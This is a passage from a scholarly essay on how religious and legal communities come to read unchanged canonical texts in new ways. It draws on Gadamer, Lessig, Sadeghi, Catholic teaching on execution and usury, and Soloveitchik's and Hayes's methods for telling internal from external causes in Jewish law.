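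Gadamer's argument shows that readers always contribute something to a text, but not that what they contribute is new or from outside the tradition. He thought that readers get many of their prejudices from the tradition itself, including earlier readings of the same text. For example, a rabbi who has studied Talmud since childhood brings it to Exodus, and the Talmud is existing commentary, not outside input.

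In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), the American literary critic E. D. Hirsch argued that Gadamer had confused a text's meaning with its significance. For Hirsch, meaning is what the author meant by the words, and it stays fixed. Significance is the relation between that meaning and something else, such as a reader's life or a later set of values, and it keeps changing. An author who comes to dislike an early book has not changed what the book means. Hirsch argued that without a fixed meaning, no reading could be wrong, and two readers who seemed to disagree would be discussing different things. He also asked how readers could fuse an author's horizon with their own if they had no way of grasping the author's first.

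The last objection seems to me the kind that Gadamer could answer, since partial access to the past would be enough for a fusion.

Hirsch's distinction between meaning and significance is useful for describing what the rabbis did. If the lawgiver in Exodus meant blinding, the rabbis, in Hirsch's terms, changed the law's significance while claiming to state its meaning.

Significance always depends on something besides the words, but that can be another verse rather than something from the interpreter's own time. When the rabbis read "eye for eye" beside the ban on ransoming murderers, for example, they related one old text to another. Hirsch partly revised his earlier view in *Meaning and Significance Reinterpreted* (1984), where he accepted that some later applications can belong to a text's meaning.

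### What nobody thinks to dispute

Neither philosopher explains why a reading changes in one decade and not in another. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig proposed an explanation in *Understanding Changed Readings* (1995). He argued that constitutional readings rest on background beliefs that nobody disputes. Drafters leave these beliefs out because they see no need to state them, and later readers supply their own. If the background beliefs change, the same words give a different result.

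A small example is the word "he" in Article II of the Constitution, which provides that the president "shall hold his Office" for four years. Americans now take it to cover women, but the framers took it to mean a man. Lessig (2010), in *Translating and Transforming the Future*, imagines someone asking Alexander Hamilton why there were no women in Washington's cabinet. Hamilton wouldn't have understood the question, so it wouldn't have embarrassed him.

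The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, has had larger effects. It guarantees every person "the equal protection of the laws". Its opponents warned that these words would transform women's rights, and its supporters called the idea absurd. Five years later the Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law. Justice Bradley added in a separate opinion that the "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" of women made them unfit for many occupations, a view that few of his readers would have found strange.

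The suffrage movement, and later women's work during the Second World War, made such beliefs debatable. *Theorizing Context* (Lessig, 2023) describes the debate as then ending in the opposite view, that the state should not assign women a place, which became as obvious as the old view had been. The Court first struck down a law for discriminating by sex in 1971. In 1996 it held that the Virginia Military Institute, a state college for men, could not exclude women, although the wording of the clause had not changed.

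This is such a good case for outside input because nobody had to discover the new reading. The amendment's opponents had already stated it in the 1860s as a reason to vote no. A century of study could have added little to it, but people stopped finding it ridiculous.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in the Virginia case. He agreed that earlier Americans had been closed-minded about women, but thought later ones should correct them by passing laws, not by rereading the Constitution. Lessig replies that Scalia himself let later beliefs change how he read an old law. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), which concerned a statute of 1789, Scalia refused to apply the framers' idea of common law because American lawyers had long since stopped believing in it, and he didn't ask for an amendment first. Lessig thinks no judge can avoid this, because a court can't function if it defies what everyone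 takes to be true.

In the colloquy *Fidelity as Translation* (1997), Lessig argued that "a constant doesn't explain change". The text and its original background stayed the same, so they can't account for new readings. His argument is right about the text but doesn't settle where the change came from, since readers can keep drawing new conclusions from the same premises, as mathematicians do from axioms.

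The law professor Michael McConnell raised a different difficulty in that discussion, asking why one side should win just because a belief has become contested. It seemed to him that courts leave contested questions to politics, and turn a principle into constitutional law only once it is widely settled. He thought *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation, fitted this pattern because the consensus of the 1860s had broken down, segregation was hotly disputed, and so the Court left it to the states. Lessig answered that equality is the default under equal protection, so an exception loses its support once the reasons for it are disputed, whether or not most people like the outcome.

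If Lessig is right, the text still matters, because the clause requires equality while the background determines which inequalities look too natural to need a defence. The background can also shift the other way. In 1969 Frank Michelman published an influential article on constitutional protection for the poor, and by 1997 Lessig thought none of his colleagues would write it any more.

Courts sometimes admit that they read a text in light of their own time. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal segregation in public schools, the justices considered public education as it had developed since the nineteenth century and declined to "turn the clock back to 1868" (quoted in Turner 2017, *Justice Antonin Scalia's Flawed Originalist Justification for Brown v. Board of Education*). Balkin (2020), in *Translating the Constitution*, thinks Lessig pays too little attention to outside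 influences. Lessig explains changes in interpretation largely through judges' efforts to be faithful to the Constitution and to their role, while Balkin would add political parties, social movements and the growth of the state.

### The Hanafi jurists and women's prayer

Lessig's judges seldom notice what they are adding. In *The Logic of Law Making in Islam*, Sadeghi approaches the problem from the opposite direction, asking how much the jurists' methods could have determined. The Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, took shape in Iraq in the eighth century. Sadeghi writes that its early rulings drew partly on the Prophet's practice and partly on tribal law, local custom and personal judgment. By the ninth century, jurists accepted that hadith, reports of what the Prophet said and did, overrode any law without a basis in revelation. They then found that many of their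 inherited rules conflicted with hadith.

According to Sadeghi, jurists mostly kept the existing rules and explained the hadith away, rather than starting again from the texts. A jurist might argue that a later command had cancelled a report, that a general statement had a narrow scope, or that a report was inauthentic. In Sadeghi's account, jurists interpreted scripture with the law already in hand and produced reasons why scripture agreed with it, whereas the usual account of Islamic law has them deriving the law from scripture.

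His cases concern women and prayer. Hanafi jurists disapproved of women holding their own congregational prayers, although reports described the Prophet's wife Aisha leading other women in prayer. A standard explanation was that she did so at the beginning of Islam, before the practice was cancelled. Al-Saruji, a Hanafi judge who died in Cairo in 1310, objected that Aisha was too young to lead prayers at the beginning of Islam, since she was still a child when the Prophet moved to Medina. Hanafi jurists continued to disapprove of the practice despite this objection.

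The Hanafi school's rules about women going to the mosque changed, although nobody had found a new hadith. The Prophet had told men not to keep women from mosques. Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, nevertheless discouraged young women from going, and let old women attend at dawn, sunset and night. Later Hanafis explained his choice of prayers by saying that dissolute men were asleep at dawn and at night, and busy eating at sunset. Eventually the school disapproved of women of any age attending any prayer, on the ground that the times had become corrupt.

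Sadeghi proposes measuring a method's flexibility by how likely it is that the method could justify a possible law picked at random. Methods could range from strict ones that allow only one law to completely flexible ones that allow them all. If a method is completely flexible, the texts and the method together can't explain why jurists settled on any particular law. If a method could justify each of eight rival rulings, choosing among them takes three bits of information that the texts did not supply. Rulings that seem to contradict scripture are the hardest to justify, so a school that can justify even these could probably justify most others.

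Sadeghi concludes that the methods Hanafi jurists used in practice were too flexible to generate the laws. Young, in a review of *The Logic of Law Making in Islam*, places this view at the extreme end of scholarly opinion because it gives legal reasoning no role in answering new questions. Sadeghi also draws this conclusion about a whole school from only a few rules about prayer, and grants that more case studies could refine it.

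Even if he is right, the missing information didn't have to be new. Most of it was the school's own inherited law, which a Hanafi in 1200 had in his books along with the hadith. Flexible methods produced stability in this case, and only the change in the rules on mosques needs an outside explanation. The corruption of the times is an obvious candidate, though moralists in every generation seem to have seen corruption in their own times.

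### Prisons and dignity

Catholic teaching offers a case in which the interpreters themselves listed what was new. In August 2018 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (2018), the Vatican's doctrinal office, published a new paragraph 2267 for the Catechism, the church's official summary of its beliefs. The Catechism isn't a canonical text, since popes can rewrite it, but it states how the church reads texts that they can't. The old version allowed execution where nothing else could protect people. The new one calls the death penalty "inadmissible" and gives three considerations that had emerged:

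- a growing awareness that people keep their dignity even after very serious crimes;
- a new understanding of what punishment by the state is for;
- more effective systems of detention, which protect the public without taking away the offender's chance of redemption.

The accompanying letter, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018), argues that the revision develops doctrine without contradicting earlier church teaching. In its account, public authorities have always had a duty to protect the common good, and execution could be an acceptable means in the past because people understood punishment differently and it was harder to stop a criminal from offending again. The letter traces the change through John Paul II, who wrote in 1995 that modern societies hardly ever needed executions to defend themselves.

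The argument works well for the prisons. A medieval bishop who thought execution was justified because it kept people safe could learn about modern detention and change his mind without changing his values. The argument works much less well for dignity. Thomas Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century that a sinner falls away from human dignity, so killing him may be good, as killing a beast may be. Learning about better prisons would not have given him a reason to abandon that view. If people can't lose their dignity, and execution violates it, then execution was wrong in his day too, however bad the prisons were. The Vatican relies on both considerations and doesn't say which would be enough alone.

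The scriptural basis for the dignity argument is old. A note in the letter quotes the Pontifical Biblical Commission, which in 2008 based the church's stricter stance on the creation of people in God's image. Genesis 9:6 gives the same reason for the opposite rule, that whoever sheds human blood shall have his own blood shed. The Commission thought that the church had refined its position by meditating on Scripture as civilisation developed, which leaves open how much of the change came from the meditation and how much from the development of civilisation.

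### Lending at interest

The history of usury is longer and shows more clearly how outside facts enter a doctrine. The legal historian John T. Noonan told it in *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957). Jesus tells his followers in Luke 6:35 to lend and expect nothing back, and medieval theologians treated any profit on a loan as a grave sin. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied communion and Christian burial to notorious usurers. Aquinas argued that people use money, like wine, by using it up. In his view, a lender who asks for more than the loan charges twice for one thing, as a seller would by charging once for wine and again for drinking it.

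Aquinas let lenders recover a loss that the loan had caused them. He would not let them charge for profit they might have made with the money, because they didn't have that profit yet and might never have got it. This was reasonable in an economy with few investments. As commerce grew, more lenders could have put their money into trade, and theologians came to accept lost profit as a ground for charging. Leonard Lessius, a Jesuit who knew the Antwerp exchange, went further in 1605. Merchants there put a price on being without cash, and he thought a lender could fairly charge it. In the 1830s Roman officials told confessors to leave people alone if they took moderate interest that civil law allowed.

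Noonan held in 1957 that the central doctrine had survived, since the church still condemned profit on a loan without a just ground for it. In later work he described a change much more plainly, and stressed the experience of Christians who lent money for a living. Both descriptions are partly right. Fair compensation is an old value, and theologians extended it to cases that commerce had made common. But once nearly every lender has a just ground, the prohibition rules out very little. The rabbis similarly limited the law of the rebellious son by setting conditions that no family could meet. Unlike Lessius, who found his conditions at a stock exchange, they devised theirs through study.

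### Whether the powerful correct themselves

Lessius listened to merchants, who were in a good position to be heard. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks what happens when the people with the relevant experience have no power. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, without assuming that modern views are right. If people changed their minds through learning, that is a reason to call the change progress. She describes two such processes, reducing bias and trying out new ways of living, and illustrates both with the abolition of slavery.

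In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson argued that the usual methods of moral philosophy had failed against slavery. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Defenders of slavery accepted both principles but denied that either ruled out slavery in this world. A master could say that he treated his slaves as he would wish to be treated if he were fit only to serve. Asking people to make their beliefs consistent didn't clearly favour the abolitionists, because many on both sides shared premises about race, authority and the Bible that slaveholders could use.

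She thinks power biases people in their own favour, and that they seldom notice until somebody resists. In Britain the resistance included mass petitions, a boycott of slave-grown sugar and the testimony of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, who published his life story in 1789. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire less than two years later. Emancipation then tested the planters' predictions of idleness and disorder, and freed people instead founded villages, farms and churches.

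The timing is a problem for part of this argument. In an interview for Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says antislavery feeling was already widespread in Britain by the 1780s, before most of this pressure. He stresses how far people can be from acting on a moral view they hold. Early Protestant colonisers also had qualms about slavery, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, but still took over the slave economies of the colonies they conquered. Perhaps the challenge from below did less to change what Britons believed than to make them act on it. For a community that lives by a canonical text, though, acting on a belief matters as much as holding it, since a belief can leave the law unchanged, as in the case of Gregory's sermon.

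Other philosophers give reasoning a larger role. Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), compared it to an escalator, because people who step on can't be sure where it will take them. Someone who defends a practice to neighbours has to give reasons that don't simply favour their own interests. Those reasons turn out to apply to strangers and eventually, Singer thinks, to animals.

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe the process in more detail in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012). People react differently to two cases, someone points out that the cases are alike, and they look for a morally relevant difference. If they can't find one, they feel pressure to change one of the reactions. Singer's own best-known argument works this way. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid ruining their clothes, but see nothing wrong in letting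 a distant child die when a similar sum would save the child.

Animals are a problem for Anderson's view if it requires the victims to take part, since Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 without any campaigning by the cattle. But consistency doesn't determine which of two conflicting reactions to give up. Someone who sees no difference between the two children may give more money, or may feel less guilty about not saving the one in the pond. People with an interest in the outcome will tend to find the easier adjustment more convincing, and resistance can change which one is easier. The two accounts fit together better than their defenders sometimes suggest, since Equiano's book gave British readers a case to treat consistently with their other judgments.

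### Gordis on new ethical insight

In an essay discussed in First Things' *The Unmodern Jew*, Robert Gordis, a leading rabbi of the American Conservative movement, found two causes of change in Jewish law at work in every period. The first is the need to respond to new social, economic, political or cultural conditions. The second is the need to recognise new ethical insights, even when conditions have stayed the same.

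The first cause is outside input by definition. The second is harder to classify, because Gordis doesn't say where the insights come from. A rabbi might reach one by noticing what Genesis implies about people whom the law treats badly, which would be internal change, or he might absorb it from his neighbours. Around the year 1000, Jewish authorities in the Rhineland banned men from taking a second wife, a ban that tradition credits to Rabbi Gershom of Mainz. Their Christian neighbours were monogamous. Jews in Muslim lands, who had the same Torah and Talmud, mostly went on allowing polygamy. The ban was a new decree rather than a new reading, but it suggests how an ethical insight can pass between neighbours without any change in conditions that a historian could list.

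Gordis seems to have thought that new insights came from outside. He described each stage of Jewish law as a synthesis of tradition and contemporary life. Washovsky, in *Progressive halakhah*, reports a similar view from the British rabbi Louis Jacobs, who showed rabbis adopting new ethical ideas, new technology and popular practice.

J. David Bleich, an Orthodox authority on Jewish law, wrote that the law does not change. In his view, everything in it was present at Sinai, and a new problem merely prompts scholars to discover what was there. Yet he also argued for setting aside the Talmud's treatment of deaf-mutes, whom it classes as mentally incompetent and bars from serving as witnesses. He saw this as applying the same law to new circumstances, because the rabbis had assumed that deaf-mutes could not be educated and modern schools had shown otherwise.

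Bleich points out that an event can prompt people to look for a reading without giving them any of the reasons for it, a distinction his opponents tend to overlook. Rabbi Hayyim of Volozhin's duties made him notice lenient opinions that were already in his books, which counts as internal change. The deaf-mute ruling doesn't count as internal change, because Bleich needed a fact about education that the Talmud's rabbis lacked.

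### A claim that nothing could refute

The claim that new readings always require outside input becomes harder to test as its definition of input broadens. Suppose a historian finds a monk who spent forty years in a cell with one book and came out with a new reading of it. A defender of the claim can reply that the monk had grown old, or that the solitude had affected him. If any change in the reader counts as input, no possible reader could be a counterexample. Karl Popper called such claims unfalsifiable. Sadeghi applies the term to a legal method that could justify any law, and a theory that finds an outside cause for every possible reading has the same fault.

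Gadamer meant his argument as an account of what understanding is, and as such it may well be true. But then it holds for every reader in every century, Augustine as much as Gregory, so Lessig's remark about constants applies if people use it to explain particular changes. Being rooted in one's own time can't explain why Gregory rejected slavery and Augustine didn't. The explanation would have to be some difference in what reached them or in what they did with it.

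Lessig also risks circular reasoning, because the beliefs that matter most to his theory are the ones nobody mentions. If the only sign that such a belief has shifted is the courts' new reading, he can't use the shift to explain that reading. But he does offer independent signs, such as questions that would once have puzzled people and no longer do. His dispute with McConnell is also reassuring, because the historical record could count against either of them. One expects courts to act when an old justification becomes contested, and the other expects them to wait until the matter is nearly settled.

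The thesis is falsifiable only if its defenders name the outside input, date it, and identify it from evidence other than the new reading. The claim would then be that communities never change their values while their text stays the same unless such input has reached them first, and one well-documented exception would refute it.

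## How can historians tell whether a new reading came from inside or outside?

Historians can easily find possible outside causes for a new reading, because every jurist was affected by wars, prices and neighbours. If a jurist ruled leniently on loans when credit was short, the shortage may have influenced him, or he may have reached the ruling from his books alone. To show that the shortage mattered, a historian needs some idea of what he would have written if credit had been plentiful. Evidence can come from the jurist's own reasoning, from another community with the same text, or from the dates of the ruling and the shortage.

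### A swerve in the argument

Haym Soloveitchik, a historian of medieval Jewish law, uses a method he calls measurable deflection. In *Halakhah, Hermeneutics, and Martyrdom in Medieval Ashkenaz (Part I of II)* (2004), he argues that historians may claim an outside influence only when a thinker's conclusion is so untypical that he could not have reached it unless something had pushed him. If the thinker's argument is valid, and a jurist with no stake in the matter might also have made it, the historian has no right to attribute it to outside forces.

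The historian first learns how a jurist reasons when little is at stake, and works out where that reasoning would lead on the disputed question. The historian then compares this with what the jurist wrote, looking for an uncharacteristic mistake or an abrupt turn. It makes sense to ask what caused such a departure only after finding one.

The method works only with jurists whose habits of reasoning historians know well. Soloveitchik has mostly used it on the Tosafists, Talmud scholars in France and Germany from about 1100 to 1300, whose glosses have appeared beside the text in printed Talmuds since the 1530s. Anyone who studies the Talmud today absorbs their way of thinking, and Soloveitchik remarks that the hard part is thinking in any other way. The weak points in their arguments are usually subtle, so a string of gross errors stands out.

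His central case is martyrdom. In the spring of 1096, bands of crusaders attacked the Jews of the Rhineland and demanded that they accept baptism or die. Many Jews killed themselves and their children, some after reciting a blessing. Talmudic law requires a Jew to die rather than worship idols, but at the persecutor's hands.

In the following century the leading Tosafist, Jacob ben Meir, known as Rabbenu Tam, defended such suicides in a comment on the death of Rabbi Hananiah ben Teradion. As Torah In Motion's *Avodah Zarah 18* retells the story, the Romans wrapped Hananiah in a Torah scroll, put wet cotton over his heart to prolong his suffering, and set him on fire. When his students urged him to open his mouth and let the flames in, he answered that the one who gave life should take it, and that people should not harm themselves. Rabbenu Tam nevertheless held that people who fear they will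 sin under torture have a religious duty to kill themselves, according to the translation in Ethics of Suicide's *Tosafot*. He cited another Talmudic story, about young captives who threw themselves into the sea to escape forced prostitution.

In the notes to *Religious Law and Change* (1987), Soloveitchik reasons that a legal conclusion can be deduced from a principle, inferred from the sources or assumed. Rabbenu Tam stated no principle, and what legal evidence the Talmud contains supports the opposite conclusion, which is why the passage needed a gloss. Soloveitchik concludes that Rabbenu Tam took the rightness of these suicides as an axiom.

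The defence of killing children is a larger departure. Grossman, in *The Cultural and Social Background of Jewish Martyrdom in Germany in 1096*, quotes a medieval code, the Semak of Zurich, which justifies the killing on the ground that it is better for the children to die innocent than guilty. The Mishnah gives the same rationale for stoning the rebellious son. Soloveitchik thinks writers who appealed to that law were stating a religious truism, because nobody could seriously derive permission to kill from a case that, according to the rabbis' own tradition, had never happened.

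His most striking example is Solomon Luria, a sixteenth-century Polish authority who argued at length against suicide as a way to avoid baptism. Luria then permitted a man to set fire to his own house with his family inside, reasoning that someone who stays put until the flames arrive is legally passive.

The pressure behind all this hardly appears in the legal arguments. In Talmudic times, a Jewish couple facing death could expect relatives or neighbours to raise their child as a Jew. In medieval Europe the child would probably grow up Christian, which the parents believed meant eternal death. Soloveitchik points out in *Halakhah, Hermeneutics, and Martyrdom in Ashkenaz* that Talmudic law had no category for this fear, so jurists moved by it had to argue about something else.

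### What a swerve can and cannot show

Measurable deflection is a rule of evidence for deciding why a particular judge ruled as he did in a particular case. Soloveitchik, in *Introduction*, corrects people who have taken it for a theory of how law develops. Legal formalists believe that judges mostly find what the texts require, and realists believe that judges mostly bend the texts to fit their own outlook, but both admit exceptions, so neither theory can establish the reason for a particular ruling. Woolf, in *Collected Essays, Vol. I*, notes that Soloveitchik's own essay on Gentile wine traces changes in the law to theoretical study of the Talmud as much as to outside pressure.

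A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose outside pressure shaped 40 of a jurist's 100 rulings. In 10 of those it left a visible flaw, and in the other 30 he found a sound argument for what he already wanted to say. One of the 60 rulings that pressure didn't shape contains an ordinary mistake. A historian who looks for flaws will pick out 11 rulings and be right about 10 of them. But concluding that outside pressure shaped only 11 percent of the rulings would be a large underestimate, since the true figure is 40 percent.

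Soloveitchik accepts this limitation. He writes that a jurist with a valid argument may still have had an outside motive, but the historian has no basis for claiming so. Historians using this rule will also detect outside motives more often in clumsy jurists than in brilliant ones, since a brilliant jurist can usually find a respectable argument for the answer he needs. Rabbenu Tam was possibly the greatest Talmudist of his time. If even he had to depart from the usual reasoning, that suggests he found little support in the sources.

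To identify a departure from tradition, however, historians must know what that tradition required. Grossman argues that Soloveitchik judges the Jews of Germany by the standard of other Jewish communities. Scholars in Babylonia and Spain distinguished sharply between law and aggadah, the stories and lore in rabbinic literature. According to Grossman, early German rabbis treated aggadah as binding, and aggadah praises Jews who kill themselves rather than sin. Besides the captives who jumped into the sea, it tells of a mother who killed herself after the authorities executed her seven sons for refusing to worship an idol. A heavenly voice called her happy. If Grossman is right, the Jews who killed themselves in 1096 were following the law as they had learned it.

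Grossman grants that these stories don't explain the killing of children. To explain it, he turns to the Book of Josippon, a medieval Hebrew history based on Josephus, which describes the mass deaths at Masada as heroic. Rabbenu Gershom, whom tradition credits with the ban on polygamy, copied the book by hand. The chronicles of 1096 never mention Josippon, but Grossman replies that they don't name their other sources either.

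In *On the Use of Aggadah by the Tosafists*, Soloveitchik argues that medieval jurists rejected legal arguments from aggadah in 99.9 percent of cases. They used it only where the legal sources offered no guidance, or where they had to justify something their community had never doubted. He cites Isaac of Dampierre's response to the question of why the Talmud permits the execution of informers who have cost their victims only money. Isaac suggested, among other things, that some biblical verse might allow it. He could not identify the verse, so he had clearly made up his mind already.

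So Grossman sees the appeal to aggadah as ordinary reasoning, while Soloveitchik sees it as a departure from their usual reasoning. Soloveitchik's view seems stronger for the Tosafists, because enough of their glosses survive for other scholars to check how often they argued this way. The people who died in 1096 are harder to judge because, as Grossman says, the early German sages who took part left no legal discussion of what they were doing.

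Soloveitchik had argued that the Tosafists defended martyrdom because they believed their community was holy and its customs therefore had to be right. In a note to the reprinted *Religious Law and Change*, he admits that he had overlooked a contradiction, since the same scholars massively reformed the community's practice in other areas. If reverence for custom guided them only some of the time, it can't fully explain their defence of martyrdom.

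Historians can't tell from a swerve in interpretation alone what caused it, either. The Torah forbids Jews to charge one another interest, so medieval Jewish lenders used a Christian as a nominal intermediary between lender and borrower. *Some Remarks on the Evasion of the Usury Laws* describes the use of this device in an English court case of 1272. Rabbenu Tam removed restrictions on the device that his grandfather Rashi had kept. Soloveitchik at first read Tam's declaration on the subject as a response to the general demand for credit. Later he noticed how hard Tam was trying to persuade his audience, insisting that he had ruled this way for members of his own family. People eager to borrow would not have needed that reassurance. Soloveitchik now thinks Tam was addressing a scrupulous minority who kept to the older, stricter practice of the Rhineland, although he still believes that a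 wish to free up credit motivated the underlying doctrine.

Medieval German Jews applied the ban on Gentile wine more strictly than its original reason required. The ancient rabbis banned the wine because pagans might flick a little as an offering to their gods. Christians made no such offerings, and the Rhineland was full of vineyards. Yet Klein (2025), reviewing Soloveitchik's book *Jews and the Wine Trade in Medieval Europe* under the same title, explains that German Jews relaxed the ban only slightly, such as by accepting wine in payment of a debt. They refused to trade in it, at great cost to themselves. Soloveitchik attributes this to revulsion, which grew as Christians came to regard Jews as disgusting. That may be right, though Jewish law also has a principle that an enactment can outlive its reason until another court repeals it. That principle would explain a complete refusal better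 than one with an exception for debts.

A string of bad arguments sometimes means that the writer was not doing law at all. In the twelfth century, the rulers of Morocco forced Jews to profess Islam, and a rabbi whose name is lost condemned those who complied. Maimonides defended them in his *Epistle on Martyrdom*. Soloveitchik, in *A Response to Lorberbaum and Shapira*, says that one of its arguments contradicts a passage of the Mishnah as every commentator, including Maimonides, had understood it. The same argument also contains an elementary fallacy, like convicting a man of terrorism because he has two feet and so do terrorists. Soloveitchik infers that Maimonides was trying to save a community from despair and used whatever arguments might help. Critics object that he would have to show that most of the arguments were obviously flawed. Soloveitchik thinks a few are enough, because Maimonides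 did not write legal nonsense. That inference is reasonable for Maimonides but would be weak for most writers.

Bloch, who has studied the German rabbi David Zvi Hoffmann (1843–1931), thinks measurable deflection is of limited use and proposes replacing it with "proximity indicators."

Even if historians could identify an outside influence with certainty, they would still have to determine whether it was new. Measurable deflection can reveal influences from outside the legal argument, but those influences may be very old. Rabbenu Tam wrote decades after the massacres of 1096 and had presumably grown up revering the dead as martyrs. The massacres count as new outside input if the starting date is 1090, but by 1150 his axiom was already in place, much like the inherited rules that Sadeghi's Hanafi jurists defended.

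### Two communities with one text

Historians can compare communities instead of judging the quality of anyone's reasoning. If two groups start from the same text and reach different rulings, the text alone can't explain the difference, so historians can look at what else differed between them.

The two Talmuds are well suited to this question. Rabbis in Palestine produced one in about 370 and rabbis in Babylonia the other in about 650, and both comment on the Mishnah. Hayes (1997), in *Between the Babylonian and Palestinian Talmuds*, compares parallel passages from Avodah Zarah, the tractate on dealings with idolaters. The Palestinian rabbis lived under Rome and the Babylonian ones under Persia, so differences on this subject could well reflect local conditions. Hayes criticises historians who assume that they do without first considering internal causes. She examines the differences case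 by case and sorts the internal causes into textual, hermeneutical and dialectical ones.

A disagreement has a textual cause when the two communities did not have quite the same Mishnah, because somebody had revised, emended or misunderstood it. The Babylonian Talmud (52b) gives an example of revision. Rabbi Judah the Patriarch, the Mishnah's editor, taught his son that a gentile can cancel the sacred status of his own idol and of another gentile's. The son objected that Judah, as a young man, had taught "his own and a Jew's". Communities that learned different versions would disagree about idols belonging to Jews, even if they agreed about everything else.

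Hermeneutical causes lie in how people read. Hayes counts 4:5 among the passages of the Mishnah that leave gaps. It deals with ways of cancelling an idol, such as cutting off the tip of its ear. Rabbi Judah thought that selling or pawning the idol was enough, but the other sages disagreed. The passage doesn't specify the buyer. Some later rabbis thought the dispute was only about a gentile smith, since everyone would agree that selling to a Jewish smith, who would not worship the idol, cancelled it. Others thought the sages disagreed about the Jewish smith too. Assumptions about style also matter, because readers who believe that the Mishnah contains no wasted words will draw an extra rule from a repetition that other readers treat as mere emphasis.

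Dialectical causes come from the practice of argument itself. Scholars set one tradition against another, reconcile them by narrowing one, and follow up puzzles for their own sake. In one such puzzle, on folio 47a of the Babylonian tractate, Resh Lakish asks whether a palm branch is still fit for the festival of Sukkot if somebody has worshipped the tree. This is unlikely to have come up often, but a school that enjoys such questions will build up distinctions that another school lacks, and later judges may have to apply them.

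Hayes then turns to four groups of rulings for which she considers external causes. One concerns the tractate's opening rule, which forbids doing business with gentiles for three days before their festivals. The reason given, as translated in a handout from Drisha (2022), a Jewish school in New York, is that the business would please the gentile, who would then thank his idol. Samuel, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, held that in the diaspora the ban applied only on the festival itself. Medieval commentators explained that Jews there lived by trading with gentiles and had reason to fear them.

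The sale of weapons, another of her topics, is an even clearer case because a rabbi states the outside cause himself. On folio 16a, the rabbis forbid selling gentiles iron that they could forge into weapons. The editor asks why Jews now sell it. Rav Ashi replies that they sell it to the Persians, who protect them.

None of the internal examples above involves a change of value. Two communities that disagree about smiths and palm branches can be equally opposed to idolatry. Hayes's internal causes therefore show that legal rules can diverge without outside influence, which refutes the view that every difference reflects social conditions, but they don't show that reading can change what a community cares about. The external examples don't show a change of value either. A rabbi who had opposed arming people likely to attack Jews could hear about the Persian garrisons and agree with Rav Ashi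 without giving up any principle. Similarly, the Mishnah forbids a Jewish woman to deliver a gentile's baby because she would be bringing a child into idolatry. The Babylonian rabbis allowed it for pay to avoid hostility, but gave no sign that they thought any better of idolatry.

Comparison can also mislead, because communities seldom differ in only one respect. Jews in Christian Germany and in Muslim countries shared the Talmud and faced forced conversion, but Grossman observes that those in Muslim countries did not take their own lives. Maimonides, who was born in Spain, held that a Jew who chose death when the law did not demand it was guilty of suicide. Persecution alone therefore doesn't explain well what the German Jews did. But they also hated Christianity more than Jews in Muslim countries hated Islam, took aggadah more seriously and revered Josippon, and we can't tell from the comparison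 which of these mattered most. A tenth-century letter describes three Jewish sages in Otranto, in southern Italy, who died by suicide during a persecution long before any crusade. This favours an inherited tradition, at least for suicide.

Communities can also differ by chance. If a text leaves two readings equally open and two isolated communities each pick one at random, they will disagree half the time. Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Two communities may agree because the text allows only one reading, because they talked to each other, or because the same empire ruled both.

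### Arguments that had to wait

Historians can also compare when an argument first became available with when the community accepted it. If centuries passed in between, the argument alone can't explain its acceptance, so historians look for what else changed shortly beforehand. Gregory of Nyssa's argument against slavery is an extreme example.

*Rupture and Reconstruction*, Soloveitchik's essay on Orthodox Judaism in the twentieth century, describes a smaller case with more precise dates. At the Passover meal, every Jew has to eat a piece of matzah at least as big as an olive. For most of history, people ate as much as they had seen their parents eat. In the middle of the eighteenth century, two of the leading Talmudists of the time, Elijah of Vilna and Ezekiel Landau of Prague, noticed that the customary quantities of solid food did not fit the measures of liquid volume used elsewhere in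 Jewish law. The only way to make them fit was to roughly double the solid quantities.

Nobody disputed the calculation, but people did not start eating more matzah because of it. Even the most learned and careful Jews regarded it as an interesting theoretical problem that could not overturn thousands of years of practice. Around 1940 Rabbi Yeshayahu Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, again argued that scholars had underestimated the size of the ancient olive, and insisted on about twice the usual amount. Within a decade his view had begun to affect practice, and by the time Soloveitchik was writing, younger Orthodox Jews took it more or less for granted.

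The timing test is weaker than it looks when a historian has only one such case. Suppose an argument has a one-in-ten chance of winning acceptance in any generation, and outside conditions stay the same. The chance that it fails for eight generations in a row, or about two centuries, is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, so a wait as long as the one for the larger olive would not be unusual. Acceptance may also be delayed for internal reasons. Scholars may need to settle some other point first, or a more respected scholar, such as the Hazon Ish, may have to take up the argument.

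Luck becomes a much worse explanation when many neglected arguments succeed together. If ten independent arguments each had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in a given generation, the chance that all ten would succeed in that generation would be one in ten billion. The arguments were therefore probably not independent, and something had improved the prospects of all of them. The cause could still be internal, such as a new way of studying, but the historian now has a single change to look for and a fairly narrow period to search.

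### When the books took over

This is roughly what Soloveitchik found. The larger olive was one of the earliest results of a general audit of Orthodox practice. Within a generation there were detailed new books about prayer shawls, daily blessings, festivals and almost everything else that observant Jews do, and they sold in the thousands. New technology can't explain them, because Jews had been using most of the objects involved for thousands of years. The writers came from the strictest circles, and their parents and teachers had been scrupulously observant, so they weren't correcting a lax community either.

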